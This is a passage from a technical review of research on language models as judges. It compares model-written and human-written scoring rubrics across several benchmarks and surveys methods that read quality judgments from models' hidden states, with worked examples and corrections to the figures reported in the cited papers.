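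3. Score the texts. The model receives the task, one criterion with its instructions and one text, and returns a reason and a score. It does this once without examples (zero-shot) and once with sample texts and their scores in the prompt (few-shot).

GPT-4o wrote a criterion named "Creativity" for rating the chatbot answers in HelpSteer2 from 1 to 5 on whether they introduce new ideas. It then gave one answer a 4 for adding several new narrative elements.

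The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. They scored 50 texts from each of four datasets with human scores: HelpSteer2, SummEval, USR (replies in open-ended conversations) and SumPubMed (summaries of biomedical papers). For comparison, each model also scored the texts with the dataset's human-written criteria.

### Overlap with the human criteria

The models mostly wrote five to eight criteria per dataset. Across 60 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, "relevance" appeared 55 times, "coherence" 35 times and "accuracy" 30 times. "Fluency", one of the four SummEval criteria, appeared only six times.

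To measure overlap, Siro and colleagues first merged criteria that meant the same thing, such as "brevity" and "conciseness". GPT-4o then labelled each remaining criterion with the human criterion it covered, or as new if it covered none. The overlap is the share of distinct criteria with a human counterpart. For example, if a model writes six criteria, two of them merge into one, and one of the resulting five is new, the overlap is 4 out of 5, or 80%.

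Across the five models in the paper's table, with and without examples, overlap between model-written and human criteria averaged 88% on HelpSteer2, 86% on USR, 68% on SumPubMed (biomedical summaries) and 55% on SummEval (news summaries). These averages don't match the paper's statement that overlap exceeded 80% on most datasets and was lowest on SumPubMed. Overlap may be higher on HelpSteer2 than on SummEval partly because a longer human list gives a model's criterion more chances to match. The paper lists 11 human criteria for HelpSteer2, including both "simple" and "complex language", and only four for SummEval.

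Giving the models sample texts did not bring their lists of criteria closer to the human ones. Overlap averaged 78% with the description alone, 70% with sample inputs and 77% with good and bad outputs. Overlap here is the share of the model's criteria that people also use, so it does not measure how many of the human criteria the model found.

### Agreement with human scores

With the human criteria, the five models' scores had the following Spearman correlations with human scores.

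| Dataset | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.77 to 0.81 | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.31 to 0.65 | 0.43 to 0.63 |
| SummEval | 0.24 to 0.55 | 0.28 to 0.58 |
| SumPubMed | −0.09 to 0.30 | 0.06 to 0.30 |

The paper's text gives correlations with human scores of about 0.8 to 0.9 for both HelpSteer2 and USR, but the HelpSteer2 correlations in the table are all well below that. The range may have been mistakenly taken from the correlations between each model's own scores with and without examples, which are 0.72 to 0.88 on HelpSteer2.

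Even the high USR figures are less impressive than they look. Siro and colleagues also report the zero-shot results by criterion, and these correlations range from 0.25 for naturalness to 0.77 for overall quality, with most below 0.5. They don't explain why the high figures differ from these, but calculating one correlation over all the criteria together could produce the difference. Suppose people give two replies 0 and 1 on one criterion and 4 and 5 on another, and the judge gives 1 and 0, then 5 and 4. The rank correlation within each criterion is −1, because the judge puts the replies in the wrong order both times. Over all four scores together it is 0.6, because the judge correctly gives higher scores on the second criterion.

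On SumPubMed, no model's correlation with the expert scores exceeded 0.20 on any single criterion. With 50 texts, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to differ clearly from zero, so there is no sign that the models ranked these summaries as the experts did. The paper does not report how closely the experts agreed, and noisy human scores could explain some of the low correlations.

GER-Eval reports correlations with human scores only for human-written criteria, so it does not show whether a model's scores are closer to people's when the model writes its own rubric.

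### The "evaluation dialect"

Siro and colleagues conclude that models interpret their own rubrics best, human rubrics moderately well and other models' rubrics worst. In their view, each model's training shapes a distinct "evaluation dialect" that makes sense within that model but not outside it. They cite TED, the thesaurus method that compares how models and people use subjective words.

The evidence for the first part of this is stability, meaning how often a model gives the same score with and without examples in the prompt. The averages over the five models, recomputed from the paper's tables, are:

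| Dataset | Model's own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|
| USR | 76% | 85% |
| HelpSteer2 | 75% | 78% |
| SummEval | 63% | 60% |
| SumPubMed | 64% | 60% |
| All four | 69% | 71% |

Models were slightly more stable with human criteria overall, and clearly more so on USR. The correlations between the two sets of scores were also higher with human criteria, averaging 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the models' own. Stability is a poor measure of how well a model interprets a criterion, since a judge that gave every text a 3 would be perfectly stable.

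For the claim about other models' rubrics, Siro and colleagues took the criteria that GPT-4o and Llama had written for USR and SumPubMed and had the other models apply them. They measured agreement among the models with the ICC. Agreement was mostly between 0.5 and 0.8 on USR, with creativity lowest at 0.40, and below 0.2 for every criterion on SumPubMed. They read this as a failure of rubrics to transfer in specialised fields. But an appendix also reports how well the five models agreed with one another on the human criteria, and this comparison changes the picture. The averages over criteria are:

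| Criteria | USR | SumPubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Human, without examples | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Human, with examples | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Llama's | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o's | 0.60 | 0.09 |

The models agreed fairly well about conversations and disagreed about biomedical summaries, whoever had written the criteria. This is probably because scoring a biomedical summary takes knowledge that some of the models lacked. Agreement was not clearly worse on another model's criteria than on human ones, as it should have been if each model had its own dialect. The abstract also says that GPT-4o generalises across models better than Llama does, but Llama's USR criteria produced more agreement than GPT-4o's.

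The rubric survey by Chen and colleagues relies on GER-Eval to argue that model-written rubrics fragment across models, so using one generated rubric with every model is a mistake. The USR results don't support such a general warning.

GER-Eval did not examine hidden states, so the mismatch between human rubrics and models' internal representations is an assumption of the paper, not a result. The hypothesis is reasonable, but these experiments give it little support.

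### RubricBench

GER-Eval's criteria are broad qualities such as relevance. Newer evaluations often use a separate rubric of yes-or-no items for each request, which gives a model far more ways to go wrong when it writes the criteria. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write these rubrics.

The benchmark has 1,147 requests, each with two answers and a label for the one that people preferred. Nine expert annotators worked on the rubrics, which contain 2 to 10 items each. Annotators wrote the items from the request alone, so that they could not tailor the rubric to the preferred answer. Two people independently drafted each rubric, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts.

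Each judge then chose the better answer under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote from the request, and with the human rubric. Average accuracy across seven models was 50% with no rubric, 56% with the model's own rubric and 83% with the human one. The gap between the last two was 22 to 28 percentage points for every model. Zhang and colleagues report a gap of 27 points, which is the figure for DeepSeek-v3.2 (57.8% with its own rubric and 84.9% with the human one).

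More computation did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini reached 48.0% when it sampled four rubrics and 46.8% with 32, and having models revise their rubrics several times made little difference. Human-written items worked far better, even in small numbers. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two of them and 85.3% with eight.

In two examples, the model-written rubrics missed a problem with the user's request. One user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB "to handle all the cases", which is not realistic. The human rubric required the answer to say so and to define which cases it covered. The model's rubric asked for particular software libraries and required complete coverage, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything. Another user asked what 120,000 would come to over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for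 the rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded an answer that made up a rate of 3%.

The accuracy gap between human-written and model-written rubrics was largest on requests that a model should refuse. Accuracy on these safety questions was mostly above 90% with human-written rubrics. With model-written rubrics, it was between 25% and 39%, well below chance, because those rubrics checked whether the answer did what the user asked.

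Zhang and colleagues also compared the rubrics item by item. Five ways of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human items, and 54% to 76% of the generated items matched no human item. They call the unmatched items hallucinations, which is too strong, because their matching rule is strict and a sensible item can be missing from the human list. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each item was to the request. It gave 18% of the model-written items and 10% of the human ones the lowest rating, which is for items that are irrelevant or made up.

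The size of the gap depends on how the pairs were selected. The benchmark kept requests with many requirements, pairs where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone, and pairs where judge models made at least two reasoning errors. This selection is why some judges did worse than chance without a rubric. The benchmark tests judges on cases where surface features favor the worse answer, so the gap on ordinary requests is probably smaller.

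### Criteria from experts, lay users and models

RubricBench compares models with trained annotators, but the people who use a system may care about different things from the experts in its subject. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) compared criteria from experts, users and models in nutrition and maths teaching. They interviewed five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used a dietitian or a tutor, and gave the same tasks to five models. Each participant and model wrote criteria twice, once after reading the prompt and again after seeing three answers to it.

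Experts wrote criteria that drew on knowledge beyond the prompt. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required recommendations with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A model's criterion for the same question was "a detailed assessment" of the added sugars, without specifying how much would be too much. Before seeing any answers, dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria that called for follow-up questions, such as ones about the person's dietary history, while the models wrote none.

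Lay users thought more about whether they could use the answer. They asked for plain language, clear headings and food within their budget. Before seeing any nutrition answers, they wrote an average of 1.8 criteria about visual layout, compared with 0.4 for the models and none for the dietitians.

After reading the answers, people added criteria for what was wrong or missing, while the models mostly described what the answers already contained. One answer about weight loss recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful. She added a criterion ruling them out, but the models did not. A rubric that a model writes from sample outputs may therefore reward the mistakes in those samples.

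Some of the models' criteria directly contradicted the experts'. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step of a problem, while a model's criterion called for a breakdown of all the next steps. One dietitian said not to use the term "glycemic index", while a model's criterion required the answer to explain it. In both cases the expert preferred an answer better suited to the reader over the fuller one that the model's criterion required.

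The study had only 20 participants and used models from 2024 with deliberately simple prompts. Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether any group's criteria led to better scores, so their work shows what kinds of criteria each source tends to write, but not which criteria are best.

### Results with newer models

Later work suggests that newer models have not closed the gap. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on RubricBench. The model chose the response humans preferred 61.1% of the time without a rubric and 60.3% with one it wrote itself.

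A more elaborate way of generating rubrics helps a little. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics for each task and kept the one that best separated a strong model's answers from a weak model's. The system then looked for missing items, partly by writing deliberately bad answers to see what the rubric would let through, and removed items that weak answers could satisfy. The paper scored answers from eight other models with both the generated rubric and an expert's, then compared the two rankings. Their average Spearman correlation across four benchmarks was 0.36 for a single draft and 0.43 after two rounds of refinement. On RubricBench the method reached 59.8%, counting only pairs with clearly different scores. The paper still recommends having experts review the rubrics.

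The measured overlap between two rubrics depends on what counts as a match. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics from three models with physicians' rubrics for 105 health questions from HealthBench. Its score combined the share of physicians' items that a model found with the share of the model's own items that matched. The score was about 0.5 with one definition of a match and as low as 0.1 with a stricter one. Different definitions of a match may partly explain why overlap was about 74% in GER-Eval, which used loose matching and broad criteria, but much lower in RubricBench.

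They proposed a test that does not need matching. A model edits an answer as little as possible so that it passes every item in the generated rubric, and a judge then scores the edited answer with the physicians' rubric. The measure is:

transfer = (physicians' items passed after the edit − items passed before) ÷ items failed before

If an answer failed four of the physicians' items before the edit and three afterwards, the transfer is 25%. A generated rubric that captured what the physicians wanted would have a transfer close to 100%.

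Editing GPT-5.6 Terra's answers to pass rubrics written by Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, did not improve the physicians' scores. Rubrics from Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, led to a small improvement. But when Skalnes and colleagues had answers edited to fail the generated rubric, the scores fell substantially. So the generated rubrics could be used to detect that an answer had got worse, but following them added little of what physicians had found missing. That fits the maths and nutrition study, in which models listed the obvious requirements and experts added specific ones. The result covers one benchmark and one model's answers.

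The choice of rubric can also matter much more than the choice of judge. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) used checklists to grade reports on weaknesses that a researcher had planted in simulated environments. Judges passed between about 4% and about 96% of the correct reports depending on the checklist, while swapping the judge model usually changed the pass rate by only a few percentage points. After seeing 36 labelled reports, Claude Opus revised its own checklist to treat advice on fixing the weaknesses as optional and to check whether the report had missed any weaknesses. The labelled reports gave it information about the human standard that was missing from the task description.

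### Missing criteria or unwritten ones

Model-written rubrics may do badly because the models don't come up with the right criteria, or because they judge by something they don't write down. In the second case, the rubric is a poor description of how the models choose.

If the model's list is missing criteria, a judge should do better when given them, and people who have to follow the list should do worse. RubricBench found both. The same judges gained about 26 points from the human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues also asked two people to judge 100 of the pairs. The two were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with rubrics that Gemini had written. Gemini scored 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with its own. The people could presumably see what was wrong with some of the answers they chose but had to follow the list. The study does not report their accuracy without a rubric.

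If models judge by something they don't write down, they should sometimes do better without their own rubric. Sun and colleagues found this when they tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on three general benchmarks of human preferences. Its average accuracy was 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with one it had written, so whatever it used to choose between answers was better than the criteria it listed. On RubricBench, the same model did slightly better with its own rubric (59.0%) than without one (55.2%). The difference makes sense because RubricBench selects pairs on which a judge's unwritten standard is likely to fail.

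Judges also depart from rubrics that are correct. In one RubricBench case, the human rubric required complete code that the user could drop into a program. The judge wrote that answer B failed this requirement, then chose B for its better explanation. In another case, both answers passed every item, and the judge broke the tie with a health consideration that was not in the rubric. Zhang and colleagues treat such cases as errors in applying the rubric, but the cases are also direct evidence that judges use standards outside it.

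The weight given to each criterion also matters. When Sun and colleagues used criteria and weights learned from human preference data, GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8% on RubricBench, nearly the 83.1% it reached with human rubrics. With the same criteria weighted equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%. Much of what the judge had lacked was therefore the relative importance of the criteria, which a plain list does not contain. The learned criteria and the human rubrics led to different verdicts on 27% of the pairs, so different criteria can reach similar accuracy.

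People, like language models, don't fully write down the standards they use to choose between answers. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human judges separated better answers from worse ones more reliably when they compared them directly (0.669) than when they scored them against a rubric (0.542). Every model tested also did better with direct comparison.

Missing criteria seem to explain most of the gap on hard cases like those in RubricBench, and unwritten standards explain why a model's own rubric can make it worse on easy ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, recommends testing separately whether a rubric measures the right thing and whether the judge applies it correctly. RubricBench comes close to this by keeping the judge fixed and changing the rubric. But when a model leaves a requirement out of its rubric, its hidden states may still distinguish answers that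 meet the requirement from those that don't, and neither the rubric nor the verdict can show whether they do.

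## Reading quality judgments from a model's hidden states

Researchers fit probes to a model's hidden states to test whether those states separate good answers from bad ones where the model's rubric or verdict fails to. They mostly use open model families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

### Contrast pairs

A hidden state holds thousands of numbers, and most of them have nothing to do with which of two texts is better. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, cancel most of this irrelevant information by comparing two states of the same model. For two news summaries and the criterion of coherence, the procedure is:

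1. Give the model the article, both summaries and the written definition of coherence, followed by "Between Choice 1 and Choice 2, the more coherent summary is Choice 1". Make a second version that ends in "Choice 2". The two versions are a contrast pair.
2. Run the model on both versions and record the hidden state of the last token, "1" or "2", after the last layer. Call these states φ(x⁺) for the version ending in "1" and φ(x⁻) for the version ending in "2".
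3. Average each kind of state over the whole dataset, which gives μ⁺ and μ⁻, and subtract the averages.
4. Take the difference: d = [φ(x⁺) − μ⁺] − [φ(x⁻) − μ⁻].

The two versions are identical up to the last token, so the subtraction in step 4 removes what they share, such as the topic of the article. The tokens "1" and "2" also differ in the same way in every pair, whichever summary is better, and step 3 removes that difference. Maiya and colleagues argue that the main thing left is whether the completed sentence agrees with what the model has learned.

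The remaining task is to find a direction that sorts the differences into "Choice 1 is better" and "Choice 2 is better". With human labels, a researcher can fit a logistic regression, which gives a supervised probe:

P(Choice 1 is better) = σ(w · d), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights that makes the human labels as probable as possible, and σ turns any number into a probability.

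Without labels, the researcher takes the first principal component of the differences d. This is the unit vector u along which the differences vary most, so it maximises the sum of (u · d)² over all pairs. The sign of u is arbitrary, so the researcher still has to decide which end stands for "Choice 1", but a handful of rated pairs is enough for that.

### A worked example

This example has four pairs of summaries, A to D, and invented hidden states with two entries each. The average state is (5, 5) for the "Choice 1" versions and (4, 3) for the "Choice 2" versions.

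| Pair | State for "Choice 1" | State for "Choice 2" | Difference d | Value along (0.71, 0.71) | Value along (0.71, −0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 4) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| B | (6, 7) | (4, 2) | (1, 3) | 2.8 | −1.4 |
| C | (4, 4) | (6, 3) | (−3, −1) | −2.8 | −1.4 |
| D | (4, 5) | (4, 6) | (−1, −3) | −2.8 | 1.4 |

For pair A, subtracting the averages gives (1, −1) and (−2, −2), whose difference is (3, 1). The four differences vary most along (0.71, 0.71), where their squared projections sum to 32, compared with 8 along (0.71, −0.71). The label-free probe therefore uses (0.71, 0.71), which puts A and B on one side and C and D on the other.

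If raters preferred Choice 1 in pairs A and B and Choice 2 in C and D, both the label-free probe and the supervised probe match them on all four pairs. If raters instead preferred Choice 1 in A and D and Choice 2 in B and C, the label-free probe still groups A with B, so it matches them on only two pairs. Logistic regression would find the direction that groups A with D. With weights of (1, −1), it gives A and D a value of 2, or a probability of 0.88 that Choice 1 is better, and gives B and C a probability of 0.12.

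A supervised probe is trained on human judgments. If it predicts the raters' choices on new pairs, the hidden states contain information that matches those choices, though it may be a small part of the state. A label-free probe is fitted to the strongest distinction in the model's states without using human judgments, so if its results match the raters' choices, that distinction is the one people make. The label-free probe comes closest to testing Siro and colleagues' claim that human criteria are misaligned with how models represent quality.

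Humans still influence the label-free version, since the prompt names the criterion and usually defines it. Maiya and colleagues also used only post-trained models, and post-training usually includes learning from human preferences. So a match would show that a model's representation fits human judgement, but not that it developed independently. Maiya and colleagues also note that, in earlier work, an instruction such as "You are a smart professor" could change what a label-free probe picked up.

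### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Maiya and colleagues tested 15 models from four families (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral), with between 0.5 and 123 billion parameters. They report F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's "Choice 1" answers that people agree with) and recall (the share of people's "Choice 1" answers that the probe also gives). Guessing at random between two equally common answers gives an F1 of about 0.5.

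Supervised and label-free probes both reached an F1 of roughly 0.8 on MT-Bench, measured against the majority vote of a human panel. The panel's members agreed with each other about 80% of the time, so the probes were about as close to the majority as one could reasonably expect. The probes also beat prompting the same models for a verdict. Probing and prompting both take two runs of the model per pair. Prompting needs two because the judge sees the answers in both orders, to cancel any preference for a position.

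Three of the other six datasets contain human ratings of text quality. NEWSROOM and SummEval cover news summaries, and HANNA covers short stories, rated on criteria such as empathy and surprise. Maiya and colleagues turned these ratings into pairwise comparisons. The other three datasets test common sense and have known answers, such as which of two endings suits a short story. Across all six, label-free probes beat prompting for every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. The prompting methods included scoring from 1 to 5 and G-EVAL's probability weighting. A label-free probe on a small model usually beat prompting a much larger model from the same family.

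Supervised probes, trained on 5,000 labelled examples per dataset, did better still, with a bigger gain on text quality than on common sense. Maiya and colleagues also used the same examples to fine-tune the Gemma models, which means continuing to train the models' own parameters. The probes outperformed both full fine-tuning and a lighter form that trains only a small set of added parameters, at every model size. The fine-tuned models were particularly weak on text quality. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake probes once there are enough labels.

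The supervised results on text quality may be somewhat too high. Maiya and colleagues split each dataset at random, so a summary that appears in many pairs can end up in both the training and test halves. The probe could then learn which summaries raters liked instead of what they liked about them. The label-free probes are trained without ratings, so this overlap can't inflate their scores.

The results are also reported only by dataset. SummEval's figure combines coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, so it can't show whether the hidden states match human judgments better on one criterion than on another.

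### Transfer between datasets

Maiya and colleagues also trained probes for Llama 3.1 70B on each dataset and tested them on the other five. The table gives some of the F1 scores.

| Tested on | Supervised, trained on another text-quality set | Supervised, trained on story endings | Label-free, trained on any other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | 0.63 to 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| SummEval | 0.63 to 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
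| HANNA | 0.62 to 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 to 0.71 |

The label-free probe gave nearly the same result whatever it was trained on. The directions it found were also similar, with absolute cosine similarities mostly above 0.7, while the similarities between supervised directions were close to zero. The label-free probe therefore seems to have found one general direction, something like "this completed sentence is right", rather than separate directions for coherence, empathy or the order of events. When the prompt asks which summary is more coherent, this direction matches human judgments fairly well.

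This counts against a strong version of the misalignment claim. A direction learned from story endings with no labels could not reach an F1 of 0.76 on SummEval if the models' internal representation of "more coherent" had little to do with what raters meant. The score is still consistent with a weaker version, in which models and people differ on a substantial minority of pairs, though the raters themselves will have disagreed on some of those.

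Oddly, a supervised probe trained on story endings did better on SummEval's news summaries (0.77) than one trained on ratings of other news summaries in NEWSROOM (0.66). Such a probe probably learns peculiarities of the raters and texts it was trained on along with the criterion.

Supervised probes improve smoothly through the layers and are close to their best by about halfway. The label-free probe stays near an F1 of 0.5 for several layers, then jumps to about 0.8. The jump comes earlier in larger models than in smaller ones of the same family. The hidden states therefore contain the information people would use to judge quality before it becomes the strongest distinction in them.

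None of this shows that the model uses the direction when it gives a verdict. To test that, Maiya and colleagues removed the direction p from the last token's hidden state x after every layer:

x′ = x − ((x · p) / (p · p)) p

With p = (1, 1) and x = (6, 4), x · p is 10 and p · p is 2, so the formula subtracts (5, 5) and leaves (1, −1), which has no component along p. If the verdicts depended on this direction, removing it should have made them much worse, but across five models the F1 of the prompted verdicts on MT-Bench changed by between −0.01 and 0.03. One explanation is that many directions separate good answers from bad, and the probe captures only one of them. Another is that a model judges a word already in the text differently from how it chooses the next one, and contrast pairs capture only how it judges existing words.

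### Combining the layers

A less radical approach keeps the judge's 1-to-5 scale but computes the score from more than the last layer. *Beyond the Surface* (Lai et al., 2025) found that middle-to-upper layers often agree with human scores better than the final layer does. The last layers prepare the model to predict the next token, which may obscure some of the information about quality in earlier layers.

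Their method, LAGER, starts from logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. It computes a logit for each possible score at each layer, combines the layers, and converts the result into probabilities:

z(s) = Σ over layers ℓ of a(ℓ) × z(ℓ, s)

p(s) = e^z(s) / Σ over all scores t of e^z(t)

Here z(ℓ, s) is the logit for score s at layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) is the weight of that layer. The final score is the probability-weighted mean, as in G-EVAL.

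Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 3 and two layers have equal weights. The middle layer has logits of 0, 1 and 2 for the three scores, and the last layer has 0, 2 and 1. The last layer alone gives a score of 2.15. Averaging the two layers' logits gives 0, 1.5 and 1.5, which raises the score to 2.35 because the middle layer's highest logit is for a 3.

LAGER leaves the model's parameters unchanged and optionally tunes only a small set of layer weights. Lai and colleagues report that it matches or beats methods in which the judge first writes out its reasoning. Unlike contrast-pair methods, LAGER scores one text at a time. It still starts from the logits for the digits 1 to 5, so it will miss any quality that the model represents without affecting those logits at any layer.

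### Latent Judges

Lai and colleagues focus on agreement with people, while *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) starts with the instability of written scores. Girrbach, Su and colleagues had 12 judge models score the same answers ten times each. Even the steadiest judges gave their own most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. The judges also gave high marks to nearly everything. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the answer GPT-4 preferred higher than the other in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so more than 40% of pairs were ties.

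They compared written scores with three kinds of rating that need no sampling, which they group under the name Latent Judges:

- the probability-weighted score, as in G-EVAL;
- the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a response is good;
- the output of a probe on the hidden state at the point where the model is about to give its rating.

The table shows how often each method picked the preferred answer, averaged over ten benchmarks, with ties in the written scores broken at random.

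| Judge | Written score, 1 to 10 | Probability-weighted | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

Prometheus-2 did not follow the prompts for the two probability-based ratings, so those ratings were useless. A probe trained on its hidden states still reached an accuracy of 0.73, higher than that of its written scores. For Phi-4, the probe did no better than the probability-weighted score, which needs no training. A probe's advantage therefore depends on how poorly the model's output probabilities reflect its internal state.

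Results for single benchmarks in the same paper are harder to trust. Moving from a ten-point to a five-point scale appears to raise Phi-4's accuracy on JudgeBench from 0.59 to 0.81 and lower it on UltraFeedback from 0.76 to 0.62. The probes show the same unusual pattern, so these rows may list the benchmarks in a different order, which would not affect the averages.

The probes did worse when they had to match a rating instead of choose between two answers. Phi-4's written scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with reference ratings, while its probes reached 0.46 to 0.47. Girrbach and colleagues trained the probes to separate good answers from bad ones, which probably pushes their outputs towards the two extremes.

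Girrbach and colleagues trained one version of these probes using answers GPT-4 had preferred as the good examples. The other version used answers from stronger models as the good examples and answers from weaker models as the bad ones. Neither set of labels came from people. The two versions had almost identical average accuracy, so knowing roughly which model is better was about as useful as having detailed preference data. But a probe trained on model strength could partly be recognising the style of stronger models. They also tried human votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and found the signal too weak to be useful.

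### Probes that copy another model

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, use a much larger model's scores as the standard. Llama 3 8B answered questions from three benchmarks of maths and science problems, and DeepSeek-V3 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria. They then gave the same scoring prompts to models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and trained small classifiers to predict DeepSeek's scores from these smaller models' hidden states. They call this approach Representation-as-a-Judge.

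They report results by criterion, unlike Maiya and colleagues. The table shows Qwen3 1.7B's F1 for separating scores of 4 and 5 from lower ones on MATH, a set of competition problems. The last column gives the size of the test set, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Criterion | Prompted verdict | Probe | Test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic consistency | 0.54 | 0.79 | 121 |
| Logicality | 0.51 | 0.84 | 98 |
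| Informativeness | 0.56 | 0.85 | 75 |
| Fluency | 0.51 | 0.93 | 27 |
| Factuality | 0.58 | 0.73 | 34 |

These F1 scores are weighted by class size. Always answering "low" would score 0.45, so the prompted verdicts were only slightly better than that. The probes beat them on every criterion. Fluency looks easiest, but its test set had only 27 answers, because DeepSeek rarely gave the lowest fluency scores and Li and colleagues kept equal numbers at each level. The same probes scored only 0.51 to 0.61 when predicting all five levels.

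Li and colleagues conclude that judging a text takes much less capacity than writing one, so a small model may represent quality well even if it can't express it. Their results support this for texts like those the probe was trained on, but transfer to other datasets was much weaker. When they trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, or the reverse, F1 for the two-way task ranged from 0.24 to 0.63. Li and colleagues describe this as comparable to the results within a dataset, but in their tables the average F1 across criteria was about 0.46 between datasets and 0.80 within them. The transferred probes did about as well as always answering "low".

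DeepSeek-V3 supplied both the training labels and the test labels. A high F1 therefore shows that a probe can reproduce DeepSeek's scores from a small model's hidden states, including any mistakes in those scores. If DeepSeek marked an answer down for logicality because of a spelling error, as GPT-3.5 did with coherence in Hu and colleagues' experiment, a good probe would copy that mistake. Finding out how well the probes match people would require testing them on human ratings of the same answers.

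### Relevance across layers and languages

Search evaluation has long used human labels, so it is a good place to check a single criterion, relevance. Here, relevance means whether a passage answers a search query, not whether a summary selects the important content. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state of the last prompt token at every layer, just before the model gave its answer, and trained a probe on each layer to predict the human label.

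For English, they used 11,386 pairs of queries and passages that people had graded from 0 (irrelevant) to 3. They put all the passages for a query in either the training data or the test data, which prevents a leak that is possible in Maiya and colleagues' random split. They also chose the layer without looking at the test results. The table shows agreement with the human grades, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more. People graded 68% of the passages irrelevant.

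| Model | Probe | Written grade | Share the model graded irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.395 | 0.430 | 66% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.427 | 0.439 | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.443 | 0.419 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.322 | 0.255 | 24% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.393 | 0.239 | 28% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.242 | 23% |

The probes did clearly better for Llama, Aya and Gemma, which graded far too many passages as relevant. Aya gave the top grade to 37% of the passages, while people gave it to 6%. For the three Qwen models, the differences were small compared with the variation between test folds. Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that the way a model habitually uses a grading scale distorts its internal relevance signal.

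The comparison favours the probes, however, because they, unlike the written grades, were fitted to human labels and so could learn how common each grade is. Adjusting the written grades to the human scale might have closed part of the gap without access to hidden states.

Relevance was hard to read from the early layers and easiest from the middle-to-late ones, after the model had combined the query, the passage and the instructions. Bernardelle and colleagues tested whether the signal depends on language, using 250 queries in each of seven languages, including Arabic, Swahili and Telugu. The queries and passages were written in those languages, not translated into them. Probes trained on one language worked to some extent on the others, but less well than on the language they were trained on. A probe that relied only on particular words should not transfer at all between languages with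 different scripts, so part of the signal probably reflects meaning.

### What counts as the right answer

The methods differ most in where their labels come from.

| Method | Labels used to fit it | Labels used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free probe, Maiya and colleagues | none | human ratings, or known answers for common sense |
| Supervised probe, Maiya and colleagues | human ratings, or known answers | the same kind of label |
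| LAGER, Lai and colleagues | none, unless the layer weights are tuned | human scores |
| Latent Judges probe, Girrbach and colleagues | GPT-4's preferences, or stronger and weaker models' answers | a mixture of human and GPT-4 labels |
| Representation-as-a-Judge, Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3's scores | DeepSeek-V3's scores |
| Relevance probe, Bernardelle and colleagues | human grades | human grades |

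The scores of 0.93 for Li and colleagues' fluency probe and 0.44 for Bernardelle and colleagues' relevance probe use different measures, and the 0.93 is agreement with a model, so they don't show that models represent fluency better than relevance. Only the probes tested on human labels are evidence of whether a model's representation of quality matches people's. Of these, the label-free probe is the strongest, because raters' habits did not influence its direction.

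The main objection to all of these probes is that they may have learned length or style instead of quality. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested this possibility directly in *Opening LLM Judges*.

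## When the verdict departs from the hidden states

A judge may pick the worse of two answers because its hidden states don't separate them as people would, and then no other way of reading the model will help. But the verdict can also be wrong when the hidden states separate the answers well. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested how often this happens by comparing verdicts with probes on the same models. They used 64 open models with 0.36 to 405 billion parameters, and 50 of the models served as judges in the main experiments.

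### Wrong verdicts on LLMBar

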